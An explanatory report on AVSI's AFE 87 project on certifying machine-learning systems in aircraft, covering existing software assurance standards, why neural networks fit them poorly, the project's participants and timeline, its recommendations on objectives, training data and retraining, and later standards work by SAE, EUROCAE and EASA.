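# AVSI's AFE 87 project on certifying machine learning in aircraft: origins, participants and questions

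## How aircraft software is assured, and why machine learning did not fit

AFE 87 was a research project on how regulators could certify aircraft systems that contain machine learning, meaning software whose behavior comes from training on data and not from rules a programmer writes. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative of aerospace companies and government bodies at Texas A&M University, ran the project and released its findings in June 2020. AFE stands for Authorization for Expenditure, AVSI's label for a numbered project that its members choose to fund. Certification is a regulator's determination that an aircraft and its systems meet the airworthiness rules. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Manufacturers have long-established methods for showing that software meets those rules, but machine learning violates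 several of the assumptions behind these methods.

US standards for airplanes and rotorcraft require that equipment and systems "perform their intended functions under all foreseeable operating conditions", as quoted in AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020). AVSI noted that these conditions could be infinite in number for a flight control function that uses machine learning. They might include rain, icing, snow, dust, changes of light and viewing angle, worn or imperfect sensors, and failures elsewhere in the aircraft.

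The FAA has since reworded the version that applies to large transport airplanes. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since September 26, 2024, requires that equipment that matters to safety "perform as intended under the airplane operating and environmental conditions". The accompanying guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), limits the severity of the external conditions an applicant should consider to what certification standards and precedent have established. That limit is useful for lightning or turbulence, where engineers can agree on a worst case, but less useful for a camera, where the difficulty is the variety of scenes, most of which are not severe.

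### From a hazard to a line of code

Four documents guide most of the work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes ARP4761 on safety assessment and ARP4754A on the development of aircraft and systems. RTCA, another standards body, publishes DO-178C for airborne software and DO-254 for airborne electronic hardware. An altitude alert, which warns the crew when the aircraft strays from their selected altitude, shows how the documents connect, though the details of the example are illustrative.

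Engineers start with a functional hazard analysis under ARP4761. They work out what would happen if the alert stayed silent when it should sound, or sounded when it should not, and grade the worst outcome. If they conclude that a missed alert would significantly reduce safety margins without endangering the whole aircraft, it is a "major" failure condition in the FAA's terms.

Under ARP4754A, the severity of the hazard determines the function's assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be. Levels run from A (catastrophic) to E (no safety effect), with C for major conditions. Engineers then design an architecture and assign each software or hardware item its own level, taking account of redundancy and other protection in the design. The software team then follows DO-178C, and designers of custom electronics follow DO-254.

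The software team receives a system requirement, such as to sound the alert within one second whenever the aircraft is more than 300 feet from the selected altitude. They break it down until they reach low-level requirements that a programmer can code from directly: subtract one altitude from the other, drop the sign, compare the result with 300, and set a flag. They record a link at every step. This provides traceability, which means that a reviewer can follow the links from the requirement down to the code, or from any line of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

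Testers write tests from the requirements. They might feed in deviations of 299, 300 and 301 feet, above and below the selected altitude, and check each response. Structural coverage analysis then measures which parts of the code those tests executed. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision. At level A, the team must also show that each condition inside a decision can change that decision's outcome on its own.

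Suppose the analysis finds three lines of code that no test has reached, and that these lines silence the alert when the landing gear is down. Somebody may have forgotten to write down a requirement, since crews descending to land do not want the alert. Somebody may instead have forgotten a test, or the lines may not belong in the code. The team has to find out which explanation is right and fix the problem.

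AVSI described the result as support for "dual claims" that the implementation is correct and that it contains only the intended functions. Most of the evidence for correctness comes from tests against requirements. Traceability and coverage provide most of the evidence for the second claim, because they expose code with no corresponding requirement. Hardware engineers use a similar technique under DO-254, relating each element of a design to a requirement. Both the software and hardware methods assume that people can read the design.

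### Why software has no failure rate

For hardware failures, the FAA's guidance gives engineers an allowable probability for each grade of severity, and these grades correspond to the assurance levels.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the airplane | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
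| Hazardous | Large reduction in safety margins; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant reduction in safety margins | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |

The target for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, and no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe. The FAA treats its numerical targets as guidelines that supplement engineering judgment. A calculated value within a factor of three of 10⁻⁹ can still count as "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

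Engineers can estimate from experience how often a pump or a circuit board breaks, and they can combine the rates of many parts to find the probability of a dangerous combination of failures. They do not assign software a failure probability in this way, because software does not wear out. A mistake in the code is present from the first flight and produces the same wrong result whenever the triggering inputs occur. The FAA therefore classes mistakes in requirements, design and implementation as errors, which may cause failures but are not themselves failures.

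Testing cannot easily supply the missing failure rate either. If a fault causes failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). To conclude with 95 percent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years on one machine. AVSI cited a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli for the conclusion that testing alone cannot practically establish enough confidence in safety-critical software.

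Development assurance is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with the rigor set by how serious the consequences of an error would be. AVSI acknowledged that this approach rests on an implicit assumption. If a team follows the process for the assigned assurance level, the safety assessment proceeds as though a software design error will not contribute to the hazard. AVSI judged this assumption arguably justified for conventional software, because existing techniques have been very effective at limiting design errors.

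### A neural network on the taxiway

AVSI concentrated on neural networks, the kind of machine learning with the largest literature. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. To train the network, engineers run labeled examples through it, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and adjust the weights in small steps to reduce the difference. If they then freeze the weights, the aircraft carries a long list of numbers and some short code that multiplies and adds.

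The system requirement for a network that processes camera images and reports obstacles on a taxiway is easy to write: report any person, vehicle or object on the taxiway within 100 meters ahead. Turning that into more detailed requirements is hard. For the altitude alert, "more than 300 feet" became a subtraction and a comparison, but nobody can write the equivalent for a baggage cart at dusk with rain on the lens. AVSI raised the same difficulty with an example from the car industry, asking what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. Developers instead supply thousands of labeled images, and the dataset takes the place of the requirements they could not write.

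Tracing backward also fails, because no requirement lies behind an individual weight. A weight in the fourth layer might be −0.037 because that value, in combination with all the other weights, reduced the error across the training set. Coverage analysis can be falsely reassuring. The multiply-and-add code has very few branches, so a handful of images would execute nearly all of it, and coverage would be close to 100 percent whether or not the network mistakes a person for a shadow.

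The one partial substitute is pruning. Engineers often delete the units and weights that contribute least to a trained network's output, and they can sometimes remove more than 90 percent of the network with little loss of performance. AVSI likened this to removing dead code. The comparison is limited because engineers prune a weight when its measured influence is small, and a weight with little influence on the test images could have more on an untested image.

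### The eight observations behind the project

AVSI listed eight questions and observations that it said led to the formation of AFE 87. It also quoted an earlier report, from 2010, in which the US Air Force's chief scientist expected that understanding how to verify highly adaptive autonomous systems might take most of a decade or longer.

Two of the eight items generalize the taxiway example. DO-178C and DO-254 contain no guidance for machine learning algorithms, and a developer may be unable to meet their objectives for low-level requirements, implementation, integration and verification. AVSI's main reason was that a network's weights and connections, which engineers can extract, do not describe its intended behavior. Engineers therefore cannot use traceability and coverage to show that a network has no unintended functions. These two items seem the most damaging, because better training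 does not remove them.

Three more problems concern data and sensors. First, developers could assemble training data for some flight tasks, but perhaps not for every routine, unusual and emergency condition, so they may have to restrict a system to the conditions its training and verification covered. Second, recorded data must represent the system's behavior over its whole foreseeable range, and anyone who trains on a simulator must first qualify the simulator over that same range. Third, radars, laser scanners and cameras can deliver degraded data because of snow, fog, smoke, an odd viewing angle, a scratched lens, poor calibration or age, so a network that performed well on clean images may perform badly in use.

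AVSI's observation about repeatability is less convincing as stated. It clearly applies to systems that keep adapting in service, because they are no longer the systems the regulator examined. But AVSI also doubted the repeatability of networks with fixed weights, arguing that nobody fully understands their internal states. A fixed network that processes the same image twice on the same hardware should ordinarily give the same answer. Engineers lack a basis for predicting its answer to a slightly different image, but that is a separate and arguably more serious problem.

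AVSI took up that problem separately. Developers train a network on a finite set of examples and expect it to generalize, but a slight change to an input can produce a wrong and unexpected output. Some of these changes are too small for a person to notice, which weakens human review, and the existing process relies heavily on that review. People also cannot reason through a large network by hand. In 2020, automated tools could find inputs that caused errors but had only a limited ability to prove that no such inputs existed.

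The last observation was about error rates. Quoting Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, who had studied the car industry's safety standard, AVSI wrote that for a machine learning component "it must be assumed that it will periodically fail". A network that classifies 99.9 percent of images correctly, at one image per second, makes between three and four mistakes an hour. Most would be harmless, since the next image may correct them, but even for a failure condition classed only as major, the target is one in 100,000 flight hours. The assurance process also has no natural place for these mistakes, which are neither random breakdowns of a part, for which engineers have rates, nor design errors that a careful team can be expected to find and remove.

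### "Necessary but insufficient"

AVSI concluded that current guidance is "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning. A network still runs as code on a processor, and both the code and the processor should meet the intent of the existing standards. But those standards cannot accommodate behavior that emerges from training inside a structure people cannot interpret. AVSI called for some additions to the guidance and looked at the Overarching Properties, a less prescriptive FAA initiative, as one possible source. The FAA has since taken a similar view. Its *Technical Discipline* page, last updated in July 2024, states that assuring the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

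Machine learning also complicates the use of redundancy. Aircraft designers commonly run identical software on several independent computers, so that the function survives if one computer breaks. If each computer fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, two fail together with probability p², which for p = 10⁻⁵ is 10⁻¹⁰. That calculation covers only the hardware. Identical copies of software share every design error, and designers have accepted this because they trusted the development process to make the software good enough. If two computers run the same obstacle-recognition network on the same image and one misses a baggage cart, the other will miss it too, so the second copy doesn't reduce the probability of a miss. AVSI concluded that designers may need to adapt their replication and redundancy strategies for systems based on machine learning, and suggested exploring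 the use of conventional safety monitors alongside such systems.

### Which editions apply in 2026

On December 20, 2023, SAE International replaced both of the documents AVSI used for system-level work with *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), or ARP4754B, and *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), or ARP4761A. ARP4754B is still the current edition, and SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026), published in June, adds recommendations for applying it. DO-178C and DO-254 remain the documents for software and hardware items.

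Jama Software, which sells requirements-management tools, says in its September 2026 guide *ARP4754B Explained* that ARP4754B keeps the core principles of ARP4754A. The detailed method for assigning assurance levels has moved to ARP4761A, and ARP4754B puts more emphasis on finding and mitigating unintended behavior. None of the changes the company lists is specific to machine learning.

Official recognition of ARP4754B has lagged behind its publication. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011), the circular that accepts ARP4754A as a method of development assurance, is still active and does not name ARP4754B. However, Jama Software reports that FAA issues lists from 2026 describe the circular as addressing the "required aspects" of ARP4754B. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) refers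 applicants to ARP4754B as guidance. A manufacturer starting a program in 2026 would do well to first agree with its regulator on which edition to use.

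## AVSI, the participants and the timeline

AVSI is a research center within the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station (TEES), the engineering research agency of the Texas A&M University System. Its members pool money and staff to work on shared problems that they do not expect to compete over. Certification suits this arrangement because aircraft makers and their suppliers have to satisfy the same rules.

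A group of US companies founded AVSI in 1998, according to TEES. The US Department of Defense and the FAA joined in 2003, and Airbus became the first international partner in 2008. Embraer of Brazil followed in 2011, Rolls-Royce in 2012 and Saab of Sweden in 2013. TEES reported that Airbus came to AVSI through a project to connect computer models of an aircraft's systems and find the mismatches before anyone builds hardware. Four of the eight companies that later worked on AFE 87 had their headquarters outside the United States.

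### How members start and pay for a project

Anyone at a member organization can submit an idea. As AVSI describes the process, a Research Committee with one person from each member reviews the idea, and an Executive Board with the same makeup decides whether it is appropriate for AVSI. Each member then chooses whether to join. Those that join each put one person on a Project Management Committee (PMC), which governs the project, and they divide the cost equally regardless of how many people each sends.

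Members also pay AVSI fees that depend on their membership class. Full members pay $25,000 a year, vote on the Executive Board and can initiate projects, according to AVSI's *Membership Types*. Associate members join one project at a time, pay a $7,500 surcharge for each, and have no vote. Liaison membership is open only to government bodies and nonprofits that the board invites. Liaison members can recommend and join projects but do not vote on the cooperative's business. They pay the same $7,500 surcharge for each project, up to a limit of $25,000 in a fiscal year. These are the current fees, which may differ from those AVSI charged when AFE 87 began.

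Under AVSI's *Intellectual Property Rights*, every participant has full access to whatever a project develops, but for three years nobody may release it without the consent of all the participating members. Material that a member brings to a project is protected for ten years. AVSI (2020) announced that the members had agreed to publish the AFE 87 report to encourage further research on certification methods. If the three years ran from the report's date, a single objection could have kept it private until May 2023.

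### Who took part

The report credits 47 people from 11 organizations.

| Organization | Role in aviation | AVSI membership in 2026 | People credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | Aircraft maker | Full | 2 |
| Boeing | Aircraft maker | Full | 3 |
| Embraer | Aircraft maker | Full | 4 |
| Saab | Aircraft maker | Full | 4 |
| Collins Aerospace | Avionics and systems supplier | Full | 6 |
| GE Aviation | Engine and systems supplier | Full | 4 |
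| Honeywell | Engine and avionics supplier | Full | 9 |
| Thales | Avionics supplier | Full | 3 |
| FAA | US regulator | Liaison | 7 |
| NASA | US research agency | Liaison | 2 |
| AVSI | Host of the project | Not applicable | 3 |

Matthew Carrico of Collins Aerospace led the project as chair of the PMC, and Donald Ward of AVSI supported him with project management. Carrico, Ward and AVSI's director, David Redman, prepared the release version. The report lists the project members collectively as its authors, so the headcounts do not show who wrote which part or how much time each person spent.

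Still, the list gives some idea of the report's perspective. Suppliers provided 22 of the 47 people, and aircraft makers provided 13. AVSI described the group as a mix of certification and machine learning specialists, with expertise mostly in commercial transport aircraft. No company whose main business was machine learning took part, nor did any organization representing pilots or passengers.

The FAA was the only regulator listed. The participants included Airbus, Saab and Thales, which are European, and Embraer, which is Brazilian, but not the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or Brazil's regulator. When Airbus joined AVSI, Redman told TEES that he expected to bring in more European companies and regulatory agencies. More European companies joined, but AVSI still did not list EASA as a member in June 2026. EASA's absence is a limitation for a project about certification, because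 a manufacturer that sells aircraft in the United States and Europe needs to satisfy both authorities.

### The FAA's role

Of the two US agencies on the list, the FAA certifies aircraft and NASA does research that the FAA uses. In September 2019, for example, the FAA began a five-year agreement with NASA's Langley Research Center on the reliability, safety and verification of complex digital airborne systems. The FAA (2021) lists the agreement among its research partnerships active in fiscal 2020.

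The FAA has been a liaison member of AVSI since 2003. According to TEES, the FAA renewed a memorandum of agreement in 2014 that authorized funding for its participation in AVSI projects for another five years. Those five years would have ended in 2019, while AFE 87 was under way. It is unclear whether the FAA renewed the agreement again. The FAA's inventory of memoranda and industry agreements includes none with AVSI. The FAA had more people on AFE 87 than any other participant except Honeywell.

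The main benefit to a regulator is time to learn. TEES, writing about an earlier AVSI project, argued that the FAA's participation would ensure certifiers understood new technologies "as they are being developed". A regulator that waits for an application has to learn the technology and judge a product at the same time, after the applicant has spent heavily on the design. On AFE 87, FAA staff could find out from eight companies which objectives of the existing standards their engineers could not meet, and the companies could learn which arguments the FAA was unlikely to accept.

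Working with applicants in this way is normal for the FAA. Its fiscal 2020 inventory lists research agreements with Boeing, GE Aviation Systems, Rockwell Collins and Thales Avionics, on subjects from safety risk assessment to vision systems for helicopters. The FAA has since worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company, on flight tests of a runway landing system that uses neural networks. Aviation Week's *FAA, Daedalean Study Machine-Learning In Avionics* reported that the research was expected to help shape certification requirements. According to RTCA, Trung Pham, the FAA's chief scientist for AI, has named extensive collaboration with industry as a guiding principle of the agency's AI roadmap.

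The FAA's participation raises a concern about its independence, because officials who have spent a year or more working out an approach with applicants may find it harder to reject that approach later. AVSI gives some grounds for this concern when it tells prospective members that they can use it to address regulators "with a unified industry voice". The FAA is both a member of AVSI and one of those regulators. Under AVSI's usual rule of one committee seat for each participant, the FAA would have had one seat on the PMC and the companies eight.

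The risk is lower because no company had a product up for approval and the FAA had no vote on AVSI's business. These facts protect better against the FAA favoring one applicant than against it gradually adopting the whole industry's outlook. Publication probably helped more, because it let people outside AVSI examine the reasoning. It also meant that the FAA did not have findings that companies outside AVSI could not see. Nobody appears to have publicly criticized AFE 87 for a lack of independence.

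The FAA's participation did not make the report FAA policy. AVSI offered its recommendations as considerations for "future guidance and policy", which regulators and standards bodies would still have to write. Separately, a 2018 law required the FAA to plan research on certifying new technologies. This led to the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which proposed a three-step approach to the gaps in existing assurance practices. Manufacturers could not cite AFE 87 as an accepted way to comply with the rules. In about 2022, speakers in the NASA-hosted talk *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II* said there was still "no recognized means of compliance" for systems based on machine learning, even those of low criticality.

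### Three tasks and 150 papers

The AFE 87 team posed four questions, about performance objectives, training data, retraining and safety monitors. It divided the work into three tasks and chose not to study particular machine learning products in detail.

The team began with a literature search to identify the machine learning methods most applicable to safety-critical aviation, find gaps in how they could be certified, and see what other industries were doing. PMC members and their sub-teams searched informally, and the project ran a formal search with defined criteria through the Texas A&M University library. The formal search used a three-step method from a book on corporate acquisitions.

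Team members reviewed more than 150 papers for relevance. They found plenty of work on machine learning algorithms but much less on safety-critical uses, and an "apparent dearth" of research on verification and validation, which check that a system meets its requirements and that those requirements are the right ones. The team found the same gap in the car, medical and nuclear industries, despite their strong interest in the problem. AVSI noted that new papers were appearing, especially from the car and aerospace industries. The finding describes the literature of 2019, not the field today. AVSI left the complete bibliography out of the report and offers it on request as a separate spreadsheet.

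The second task was to define a development process for machine learning that could fit into certification. The plan covered three cases: machine learning used only as a tool during design, machine learning used in a runtime monitoring environment, and machine learning that continues to learn in service. AVSI wrote that the team later decided to focus on the design-tool case and on criteria for data, robustness and interpretability (how well people can understand the reasons for a model's output). The change of scope is less clear than AVSI's summary suggests, because the published report also contains processes for models that stay fixed in service and for models that developers update later. The team expected fixed models to be the most common early use.

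For the third task, the team looked for ways to build a "safety net" around a function that nobody can fully specify. They asked whether an aircraft could limit such a function by switching to a simpler system when necessary, and in which cases this would make sense for certification.

### Dating the project

AFE 87 ended with a report dated May 7, 2020. AVSI approved the report for release on June 5 and announced it on June 12.

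The project's start date and budget are unknown. AVSI's announcement gave neither, and the membership fees don't show what the participants spent. The best evidence for timing comes from the report's footnotes, many of which record when a source was consulted. The earliest date is February 7, 2019, for a talk on managing large datasets, and the latest is July 31, 2019. Someone was evidently collecting material by February 2019, but the project could have begun months earlier, since its members had to agree on scope and funding before doing any research. Judging by these dates, most of the reading was over about nine months before the report was finished.

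### AFE 89, the planned follow-on

The PMC wanted a second project to try out the recommendations on a regression problem, in which a model outputs a number on a continuous scale, and a classification problem, in which it picks a category. These worked examples were to be simple enough for an AVSI project but detailed enough to show whether the recommendations were useful and complete. For each, the committee proposed work on managing training data, writing specifications, and checking the finished system by testing and mathematical proof. It also suggested bringing in university researchers to study what datasets aerospace needs.

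AVSI numbered the follow-on project AFE 89 and planned to run it from July 2020 to August 2021. The project aimed to begin developing practical methods that both developers and regulators could use. AVSI's *AFE 89* proposed a slightly smaller scope than the PMC had recommended, with one example instead of two. Participants would choose the machine learning features that fit existing assurance methods worst, develop possible solutions, and refine them on a set of models built for that example.

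There is no sign that AFE 89 ran. In July 2026, almost five years after the planned end date, AVSI still described it as "in development", with the total value and the cost per participant yet to be determined. AVSI's *Projects* page still marked it as new. As of June 2026, AVSI had posted nothing about machine learning on its news page since the AFE 87 announcement, although it published two reports on radio altimeters in December 2021 and April 2022.

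This evidence is weaker than it looks, because AVSI rarely updates its website and its newest news item is the one from April 2022. Members could also have done the work and kept the results private. However, if AFE 89 had finished on schedule, the three-year restriction on releasing its results would have ended in about August 2024, so it seems more likely that the project never started. Members of the AFE 87 committee were already helping to promote new AI standards committees at SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, and those committees may have taken up the time and money a second AVSI project would have needed.

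## What the project said about objectives, training data and retraining

The AFE 87 team set itself four certification questions:

1. What performance objectives must an applicant meet to show that a system with machine learning performs its intended function in all foreseeable conditions, given that those conditions may need limits?
2. How can anyone determine that a training dataset is correct and complete?
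3. When does a model need retraining, and how much, if engineers change a sensor, the network's structure or its activation functions (the fixed function each unit applies to its sum)?
4. Can a simple monitor with a conventional backup work for every machine learning application, and when can it not?

The first three questions concern the model and the evidence for it, and AVSI answered none of them completely. Its advice was most definite on retraining, where it recommended that every updated model be certified again before returning to service.

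### Intent, correctness and innocuity

On objectives, AVSI looked to the FAA's Overarching Properties initiative. The initiative grew out of a 2014 proposal by Mike DeWalt, then the FAA's chief adviser on aircraft software, for an assurance method that would not depend on the technology. An applicant would show that the system has three properties, rather than follow a prescribed process.

Intent means that the behavior the developers have defined is correct and complete compared with the behavior they want. The taxiway obstacle detector only had to report what was on the taxiway within 100 meters. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots would need about 110 meters to stop if the crew took two seconds to react and the brakes then slowed it by 1.5 meters per second every second. In that case, the requirement would be wrong even if the network met it perfectly. The requirement also doesn't cover a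 person on the grass two steps from the pavement.

Correctness means that the implementation meets the definition under foreseeable operating conditions. The detector must find the baggage cart at dusk with rain on the lens, as well as in the clear images that are easiest to collect.

Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behavior does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety. In the altitude alert, a reviewer could point to three extra lines of code. In a network, the extra part is more likely to be a learned behavior, such as treating standing water as an obstacle. That behavior would not be innocuous if it made a crew stop while crossing an active runway. Innocuity is more lenient than requiring every element to be traced to a requirement, since an applicant who knows about an extra behavior may keep it if it is harmless.

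AVSI called the properties "equally applicable and very salient" to machine learning but said they are no easier to demonstrate. They give the applicant more freedom in how to argue but don't supply any new evidence. Nobody can yet write down everything that counts as an obstacle, test every scene, or list everything else the network responds to.

The European research program RESSAC, which finished in late 2017, had studied whether certification could rest on these properties. It concluded that the best way to do this might be an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports specific claims and those claims support a conclusion about safety. A regulator then has to decide how much confidence the argument deserves. AVSI cited NASA-published work by Graydon and Holloway as showing that industry still had no accepted and credible way to justify such confidence.

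Suppose an argument needs three claims to be true, and experts are 95 percent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all three are true is about 86 percent. If the doubts all concern a single flaw that would defeat all three claims, it is 95 percent. Part of the difficulty is that the experts' figures are opinions, and perhaps nobody knows how the doubts are related. AVSI warned that this missing theory could eventually determine how quickly machine learning enters aircraft.

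AVSI also borrowed the car industry's concept of an "operational design domain", the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which developers have tested a vehicle and allow it to operate. For the detector, these might be daylight, dry pavement and 12 named airports. This is a sensible way to limit the foreseeable conditions, but a person or a system must then detect when the aircraft leaves them.

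AVSI said that requirements should state an acceptable error rate but did not propose one for any assurance level, and this lack of numbers is the largest omission. Several of its 26 recommendations are only to investigate something, such as the reason for using machine learning or for choosing a neural network. An applicant could use the recommendations as an agenda for a first meeting with the FAA, but not to show that a detector was good enough.

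### Data in the place of requirements

AVSI's development process begins with written requirements, including margins of error. The team then assembles its datasets and puts them under configuration control, recording which version is in use and every change made. It considers which kinds of model could do the job, chooses one, and trains versions with different structures. It prunes the version that best meets the requirements and tests it on new data. The team then turns the model into code, installs the code on the target hardware and checks it with more data. DO-178C and DO-254 cover the coding and installation.

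Written requirements can still specify the type, range and format of each input, but the labeled images have to specify the rest. A missing image or a wrong label can therefore have the same effect as a missing or wrong requirement in conventional software. AVSI proposed minimum criteria for the data, shown here with illustrative examples.

| AVSI's criterion | Example for the taxiway detector | How a team might check it |
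|---|---|---|
| Representative of the problem and of how the system will be used | Images cover night, rain, de-icing trucks and the airports served | Expert judgment, since no complete list of scenes exists |
| In the expected format | Every image has the right resolution and color order | Automatically |
| Free of discrepancies and missing values | No blank frames or contradictory labels | Mostly automatically |
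| Checked for dependencies on other inputs | The camera's exposure setting varies with the time of day | Statistical tests |

The criteria that a computer can check are the less important ones. AVSI wanted developers to prevent corruption of labels and to check that every training example has one, but an example can have the wrong label. AVSI also wanted the data to include enough rare examples, yet its dataset criteria included eliminating outliers. A photograph of a deer on a taxiway is both a rare example and an outlier, and AVSI gave no rule for deciding which outliers to keep.

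Unrepresentative data can also produce a model that scores well for the wrong reason. AVSI told the story of a military classifier that seemed to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned to tell overcast days from sunny ones. The page AVSI cited is titled "The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend", so the story is better treated as an illustration than as evidence.

AVSI recommended dividing the data into three separate sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the weights and the test set to check that the chosen model behaves as required on new examples. They reserve the verification set for checking the finished code on the target hardware, because the installed version may not behave exactly like the trained model. For example, engineers may round the weights to make the code run faster.

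Keeping the sets apart helps expose a network that has memorized its training images, but it does not reveal a gap that all three sets share. Suppose the team collects its images at 12 airports where it never snows, and the detector makes no mistakes on 30,000 independently chosen verification images. The team could then be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about one in 10,000 for scenes of the same kind, but it would not know the error rate in snow.

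AVSI concluded that, with the technology and practice of the time, "a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification". Anyone who reads the altitude alert's specification can tell what should happen at 412 feet, even if no one has tested that value, but a set of examples does not define the right answer for the cases between them. AVSI found no guarantee that a training set was complete, or even representative of the possible inputs. It thought careful curation could do much to address this but called for research to establish more formal evidence.

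AVSI made some progress on the correctness of training data but did not find a method for proving its completeness. Instead, it proposed that datasets should improve with use. Systems would detect inputs that lead to undesired behavior, and developers would add those inputs to the data for future retraining.

### Three ways to use learning, and what happens when a model changes

How much retraining matters depends on how much of the machine learning system is on the aircraft. In the simplest case, engineers use machine learning only as a design aid. They might use it to find good settings for the feedback loops in a flight control system, which otherwise takes a long series of simulations, laboratory work and flight tests. They then put the settings into a conventional controller and check them with established methods, such as measuring how close the loop is to instability. Because the learning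 algorithm is not on the aircraft, retraining is an ordinary design change.

A fixed model is used in flight, but its training ends before certification. The team freezes its structure and weights, puts them under configuration control and disables any means of changing them in operation.

AVSI advised against models that keep learning in service. Such a model would no longer be under configuration control, and it could develop behavior that nobody had assessed or learn the wrong lesson from experience. Crews also need the model to behave consistently, because their training and standard procedures depend on it. AVSI still wanted developers to benefit from service data, so it recommended a loop in which models learn on the ground.

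If crews report that the taxiway detector misses tow bars covered in snow, the developer collects images from the fleet and curates them, which includes labeling them and removing corrupted ones. AVSI warned that retraining a frozen model on operational data may expose it to deliberate manipulation. After curating the images, the developer retrains the model, freezes it again, and repeats the verification and validation. These checks have to include the old scenes, because training on the new images may have made the model worse at detecting other things, such as people. AVSI recommended recertification before the update goes to the fleet, at least until the industry has more experience with fixed models.

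This answer is cautious, and probably the right one for 2020. But the detector keeps missing tow bars until the loop is complete, so the operator may have to stop relying on it in snow.

AVSI did not say how much retraining a particular change requires, although its question mentioned changes to sensors, network structure and activation functions. Without traceability, engineers cannot look up which parts of a network a change affects. A new activation function changes the numbers that later layers receive, so the old weights may no longer suit them, and the team would probably have to retrain the whole network.

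A new camera is a harder case because a slight difference in color response might require no retraining, a few hundred new images or an entirely new dataset. The team can't find out which from its existing images alone, because the old camera took them. Under AVSI's process, the team would verify the changed system again in any case. This reduces the danger, but a manufacturer still wouldn't know what replacing a camera would cost.

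### The standards AVSI asked for, and the drafts of 2026

AVSI asked standards bodies to consider writing standards for curating training datasets, training models, making safety assurance cases for machine learning, and using simulation and modeling in assurance. The main industry effort is now a single document, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A joint committee of the two bodies, known as G-34 and WG-114, has worked on the subject since 2019.

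The committee first published SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which reviewed the problem and set out what a new standard would need to contain. The standard is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave a target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026. Companion reports on use cases and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, are due in June 2027.

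As SAE International and EUROCAE described the draft in 2025, developers treat one or more models and the data processing they need as a single "machine learning constituent". Existing standards still apply to the system around it. The developers' objectives vary with the effect on safety, and models are judged by their performance against thresholds and accepted levels of error. This comes closer to giving developers usable objectives than AVSI's three properties do. However, the first issue of the standard only goes up to assurance level C. If missing an obstacle on the taxiway could be hazardous or catastrophic, the detector would need level B or A, and its developers could not use the standard.

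The draft also calls for system-level requirements on data quality, a subject on which AVSI wanted guidance. It is as cautious as AVSI about retraining, covering only models that developers train offline on labeled data and that do not adapt in service. This restriction leaves open the question of the new camera, because a team can change a camera and retrain the model offline.

AFE 87 and this work share at least one contributor, and probably two. EUROCAE lists AVSI's David Redman, who helped prepare the AFE 87 report, as the committee's document editor. The committee's secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski, is probably the Radek Zakrzewski whom AVSI credited as a Collins Aerospace participant. AVSI had said that project members intended to promote their recommendations in these committees. Some of the thinking probably carried over, but the committee's 2025 presentation does not mention AFE 87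 or attribute any part of the draft to it.

EASA's work has a better documented origin in a joint study with Daedalean, the Swiss company that later worked with the FAA. EASA developed its process for "learning assurance" in that study. According to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, the agency used findings from the study and its successor to draft its first guidance, released for comment in April 2021. EASA's reasoning resembled AVSI's. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that assurance should shift toward the data and the learning process, and that the main challenge was to guarantee adequate performance on unseen data.

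EASA's work has since become broader in scope than AVSI's. Its guidance now covers systems that assist people and systems that cooperate with them. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending it to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the human user may not be present. EASA is still developing binding requirements. It published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that comments had closed in March but EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

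A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for Asia-Pacific regulators covers the same topics as AVSI's answers. On objectives, EASA suggests asking applicants what the system is for, where its operating limits lie and what it should not be used for. On data, it suggests asking how applicants selected, labeled and protected their datasets, and EASA has funded research on methods for assessing completeness and representativeness. On changes in service, it suggests asking how applicants will detect declining performance and "data drift", in which inputs gradually diverge from those used in training. A developer could use drift monitoring to decide when to retrain, which AVSI had left vague, but monitoring does not show how much retraining is enough.

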